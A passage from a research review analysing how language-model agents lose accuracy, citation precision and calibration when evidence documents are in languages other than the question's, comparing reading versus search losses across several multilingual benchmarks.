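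The result is good evidence against switching as the main cause, but it doesn't show that switching is harmless. Removing the switch could have helped a little, and the translated prompt could have done enough harm to outweigh that. A translated question can also lose a name or a clue, so weaker instruction-following may not explain the whole drop in performance. Both models come from OpenAI, and Zeng and colleagues found no prompt language that was best for all ten of their models.

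A different experiment supports the same conclusion. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, gave models questions that need two documents to answer. One question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The first document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and the second says she was chief of protocol. The researchers discarded every question that a model could answer from only part of the evidence, then translated the rest into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese.

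Answers were scored by F1, which here measures word overlap with the answer key. Google's Gemma-3-27B scored 48.2 when the question was in English and both documents were in other languages. It averaged 42.1 when the question and both documents were all in the same non-English language. The six-point difference is close to the penalty for the GPT-OSS models, but some of it may come from the scoring. Word matching is less reliable in Chinese because it is written without spaces between words. The all-Chinese score was by far the lowest, and without it the difference shrinks to about three points.

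### The document with the answer matters most

For English questions, the language of the linking document made almost no difference. Gemma scored 56.1 with both documents in English, 55.5 when only the linking document was in another language, and 48.6 when only the document with the answer was. Meng and colleagues found the same pattern in three other models.

This suggests that the models can usually follow a lead in a foreign-language document but have more trouble extracting the answer and putting it into the language of the question. Some of the gap could again come from scoring, because a correct answer translated back from Arabic may share few words with the answer key. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 classify 2,500 of Gemma's predictions, with separate categories for factual errors and imprecise translations. For English questions, the change of language mainly added factual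 errors, so scoring is probably not the whole explanation.

The models don't seem to find it harder to combine facts when the languages are mixed. Meng and colleagues also asked each step as a separate question and looked for cases where a model got both steps right but the full question wrong. With English questions, these cases made up 14% of the wrong answers when everything was in English and 11% when the languages were mixed. The share was also lower with mixed languages for French, Arabic and Chinese questions. So most of the extra errors seem to come from reading one of the documents.

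Longer chains of documents may make the problem worse. With English questions, having at least one document in another language lowered Gemma's score by 5.3 points when the question needed two documents, 5.6 when it needed three and 9.6 when it needed four. Only 182 questions needed four documents, so the last figure is uncertain. BrowseComp questions often need more than four steps.

Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli (2026) tested language mixing on a larger scale in *XHotpotQA*. They translated 7,405 two-document questions and put each paragraph in a language chosen at random from 24. Three models, given only the sentences that support the answer, scored 10 to 16 F1 points lower when neither supporting paragraph was in the question's language than when one was. A separate model, trained to pick the supporting sentences out of about ten paragraphs, lost less than two points.

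These results are weak evidence that reading suffers much more than searching, because picking sentences from ten paragraphs is far easier than finding a page among 100,000, and the selecting model was trained specifically for this task. The readers were also older models, such as GPT-4o mini and Qwen2-72B. The test doesn't measure how much worse they do than in a single language, because the random assignment of languages left almost no questions with matching languages throughout. The readers scored 14 to 22 points higher when the paragraph with the answer was in the language of the question. In that case a model can copy the answer, while otherwise it has to translate a name, and its translation may not match the answer key.

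The effect is smaller in a test with more forgiving grading. Liu, Trenous and colleagues (2025), in *XRAG*, wrote questions that combine two recent news articles and had three language models judge whether each answer meant the same as the key. One question asks whether the United States or Germany won its first gold medal of the 2024 Olympics earlier. A German article reports a swimming final on 27 July, and an English one reports that the Americans won the last race of the same day. The model also gets six related articles that don't contain the answer. The researchers then replaced the foreign parts with English versions, one kind at a time, and averaged GPT-4o's accuracy over German, Spanish, Chinese and Arabic:

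| What is in English | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One supporting article and three distractors | 57.6% |
| The question and expected answer as well | 58.3% |
| Both supporting articles as well | 61.2% |
| Everything | 61.6% |

Translating the supporting article into English accounts for 2.9 of the four points, and it raised the score in all four languages. Google Translate produced the English versions, so any errors in them would make the measured gain too small. Liu and colleagues conclude that models struggle mainly with reasoning over articles in different languages, and less with writing the answer in another language. The prompt penalty also looks less general here, since asking the question in English raised GPT-4o's score by only 0.7 points.

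In another version of the test, every article was in English and only the question was in another language. Companies often deploy systems this way, according to *Distill Where the Student Goes* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.4% for English questions to an average of 55.5% for questions in other languages. Some of this drop occurred because all five models sometimes answered in English, and Liu and colleagues counted those answers as wrong regardless of their content.

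### How much of the loss comes from reading?

When GPT-OSS-120B had to search, its score fell from 38.1% with the original documents to 15.2% with the translated ones, a loss of 22.9 points. In the oracle test, it lost 9.4 points. The simplest way to divide the loss is subtraction, which attributes 9.4 points to reading and the remaining 13.5 to search.

Reading errors lower accuracy by fewer points when an agent has to search, because it can only misread evidence it has found. In the oracle test, translating the documents lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 94.7% to 85.3%, a loss of about one correct answer in ten. With search, its accuracy on the original documents was only 38.1%. Losing the same share of those answers would lower it to 34.3%, a drop of 3.8 points. On this calculation, search accounts for the other 19.1 points of the loss.

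The two methods give very different pictures of the same results:

| Agent | Loss with search | Reading, by subtraction | Reading, by scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21.0 points | 12.8 | 4.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.9 points | 9.4 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 20.6 points | 4.7 | 1.9 |

Reading is the larger problem for GPT-OSS-20B under the subtraction method, but by far the smaller one under the scaling method. The scaling result also depends on the order of the steps. If search gets worse first, GPT-OSS-120B has fewer correct answers left to lose, and the further loss from reading is only 1.7 points.

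Neither method fully explains the causes, because agents read while they search. If an agent overlooks the valve maker's Korean name on one page and so never finds the annual report, both methods count this as a search failure, although it began with a reading error.

The oracle test also makes reading easier than it is in practice, because the agent can treat every document as relevant, while a searching agent has to pick out the useful pages. Even in English, this makes a difference. In the test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o's accuracy on the English questions was 75.4% with only the two supporting articles and 62.4% when six distractors were added.

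A third estimate, based on the published results, compares runs in which the agent found about the same amount of evidence. With the original documents and the weak retriever E5, GPT-OSS-20B had an evidence recall of 24.3% and an accuracy of 20.8%. With the translated documents and the strongest retriever, its recall was 24.0% but its accuracy was only 11.9%. The amount of evidence therefore doesn't explain the loss of about nine points in accuracy. For GPT-OSS-120B, recall on the translated documents was slightly higher than in one run on the original documents and slightly lower than in another, and the loss was six or seven points.

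These figures fall between the other two estimates and include reading errors made during the search. They're still rough, because different retrievers find evidence for different questions, and an average of half the evidence found could mean half for every question or all of it for half the questions. Shortened search results could also cause part of the loss, if the excerpts cut off more of a translated page than of an English one.

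The same comparison is the only evidence on how well DeepSeek-V4-Pro reads. With the original documents and BM25, it reached 51.1% recall and 45.1% accuracy. With translated documents and the strongest retriever, its recall was slightly higher, at 53.8%, but its accuracy was lower, at 42.3%. This accuracy gap of roughly three points suggests that it loses less in reading than the GPT-OSS models do.

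An experiment could separate the loss from reading and the loss from search much more cleanly. Each translated document in XBCP has an English original, so the retriever could rank the translations while the agent reads the originals. Any loss would then come from finding the documents. If the retriever instead ranked the originals and the agent read the translations, the loss would come from reading, including its effect on later searches. Lu and colleagues don't report either experiment.

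### Citations

The agents in XBCP cited sources less often when the evidence was in another language, and more of their citations were wrong. The table gives results first with the original documents, then with one evidence language per question.

| Agent | Answers with citations | Citation precision | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.4% → 30.4% | 66.3% → 42.6% | 34.6% → 42.6% |
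| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.6% → 42.7% | 50.9% → 26.3% | 42.5% → 57.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 41.5% → 25.7% | 72.4% → 61.1% | 36.2% → 45.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 88.1% → 74.5% | 85.8% → 70.8% | 11.9% → 19.4% |

GPT-OSS-120B's citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the answer, fell by almost half, to only about one in four. With the translated documents, 248 of its 354 answers with citations didn't cite a single supporting document. In 164 of those 248 answers (66%), the error began with the search, because the model never retrieved a supporting document and instead cited English distractors on a similar topic.

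In the other 84 cases, the agent had a supporting document in its results but cited something else. Lu and colleagues point out that such cases make up a smaller share of the errors after translation because the searches return fewer supporting documents. However, the two GPT-OSS models became worse at citing the supporting documents they did find. Among answers with citations for which a search had returned a supporting document, GPT-OSS-120B failed to cite any supporting document in 26% of cases with the originals and 44% with the translations. The rate rose from 26% to 46% for GPT-OSS-20B but fell from 17% to 15% for Qwen3.6, the best reader in the oracle test.

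A translated run usually returns fewer supporting documents per question, which gives the agent fewer chances to cite one. But this is also true for Qwen3.6, so it probably doesn't explain the whole rise in the other two models.

In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025) isolated this kind of error. They had OpenAI's o3 write short English reports on everyday questions, citing English documents, and kept 792 sentences whose single citation passed two checks. They then gave six other models a sentence with all the documents and asked for the number of the document that supported it. They translated only the supporting document and left the rest in English. Llama-3.3-70B chose correctly 85.9% of the time when that document was in English, 77.4% in French, 69.2% in Korean and 67.3% in Swahili. Gemma-3-27B did better, with 86.2% in English and 74.0% in Swahili.

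Ki and colleagues describe this as a preference for English. They found that when the question is in another language, the models favour documents in that language. They also report that models sometimes cite English documents that are irrelevant to the question. Word matching could explain part of the measured effect. The model o3 wrote each sentence from the English document, so the sentence and the document probably share phrases that disappear in translation. A test with sentences written from the Korean or Swahili version would show how much of the gap remains.

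### Confidence

Agents also become less reliable judges of their own answers. When the documents were translated, GPT-OSS-120B's calibration error, the mismatch between its stated confidence and how often it is right, rose from 42.5% to 57.5%. Since this agent is heavily overconfident, the error should be close to its average confidence minus its accuracy. That would mean its average confidence fell from about 81% to 73%, while its accuracy fell from 38% to 15%. The exact averages depend on how the researchers calculated the error.

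DeepSeek-V4-Pro lowered its confidence more than GPT-OSS-120B did. By the same calculation, its average confidence fell 15 points, from about 77% to 62%, while its accuracy fell 22 points. Its stated confidence is still somewhat useful, although less so than in English. A stated confidence of 73% from GPT-OSS-120B is of very little use in judging whether an answer is right.

More reasoning effort helps less when the evidence is translated. Raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from medium to high cut its calibration error by 11 points with the original documents but by only five with the translated ones.

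### Translating pages before reading them

An agent can also translate the pages it opens. *CroSearch-R1* (Qi, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this when it answers questions using Wikipedia in English, French, Arabic and Thai. The system searches first in the language of the question and then, if it needs more, in all four languages. A translation model translates the retrieved passages into the language of the question, and the answering model compares them with the results of the first search.

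When Qi and colleagues trained a separate model without the translation and comparison steps, the share of answers that matched the answer key fell from 40.9% to 38.5%. A second score, the share of the key's three-character sequences that appear in the answer, fell from 61.4% to 55.7%. This larger drop suggests that some of the benefit comes from giving names in the expected form. The comparison is only indirect evidence about reading, because the model trained without these steps may also have searched differently. Both models were small, with three billion parameters.

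Translation made a much larger difference in one fact-checking study, though its scores are hard to interpret. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) gave two small, older models 190 claims in each of four languages. The evidence for each claim was a professional fact-checker's article from which another model had removed any sentence that revealed the verdict. Two further conditions used the Greek and Romanian claims after GPT-4o mini had translated them into English.

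| Claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.0% | 58.4% |
| German | 70.5% | 63.7% |
| Greek | 24.7% | 46.8% |
| Greek, translated into English | 64.2% | 51.1% |
| Romanian | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| Romanian, translated into English | 50.5% | 42.6% |

Translation more than doubled Llama's scores in both languages. Qwen, which started higher, gained four points in Greek and eight in Romanian. Shah doesn't make clear whether the articles in these conditions were also in English, so the gains could come from easier claims, easier evidence or both.

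The larger problem is that the correct verdict was almost always "refuted". Fact-checkers had refuted 181 of the 190 English claims, 171 of the Romanian ones and 161 of the Greek ones, and none of the claims was true. Shah warns that accuracy therefore largely reflects how often a model answers "refuted". A model that always gave that answer, without reading anything, would score 95% in English. Llama may have scored low in Greek because it misunderstood the articles, or only because it answered "not enough evidence" more often when the text was in Greek.

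The German figures raise a further doubt about which claims the accuracy score covers. Shah writes that it covers only refuted claims, of which there were 109 in German. But no whole number of correct verdicts out of 109 rounds to the reported 70.5%, while 134 out of all 190 German claims does.

Two other language models also rated the quality of the explanations, and their average rating fell from 19.0 out of 25 in English to 13.5 in Romanian. The gap is therefore less likely to come only from which verdict a model tends to give. However, the claims differ between languages, so some of the fall may come from harder claims. A better test would use the same claims in every language and include true ones, so that a model couldn't score well by refuting everything.
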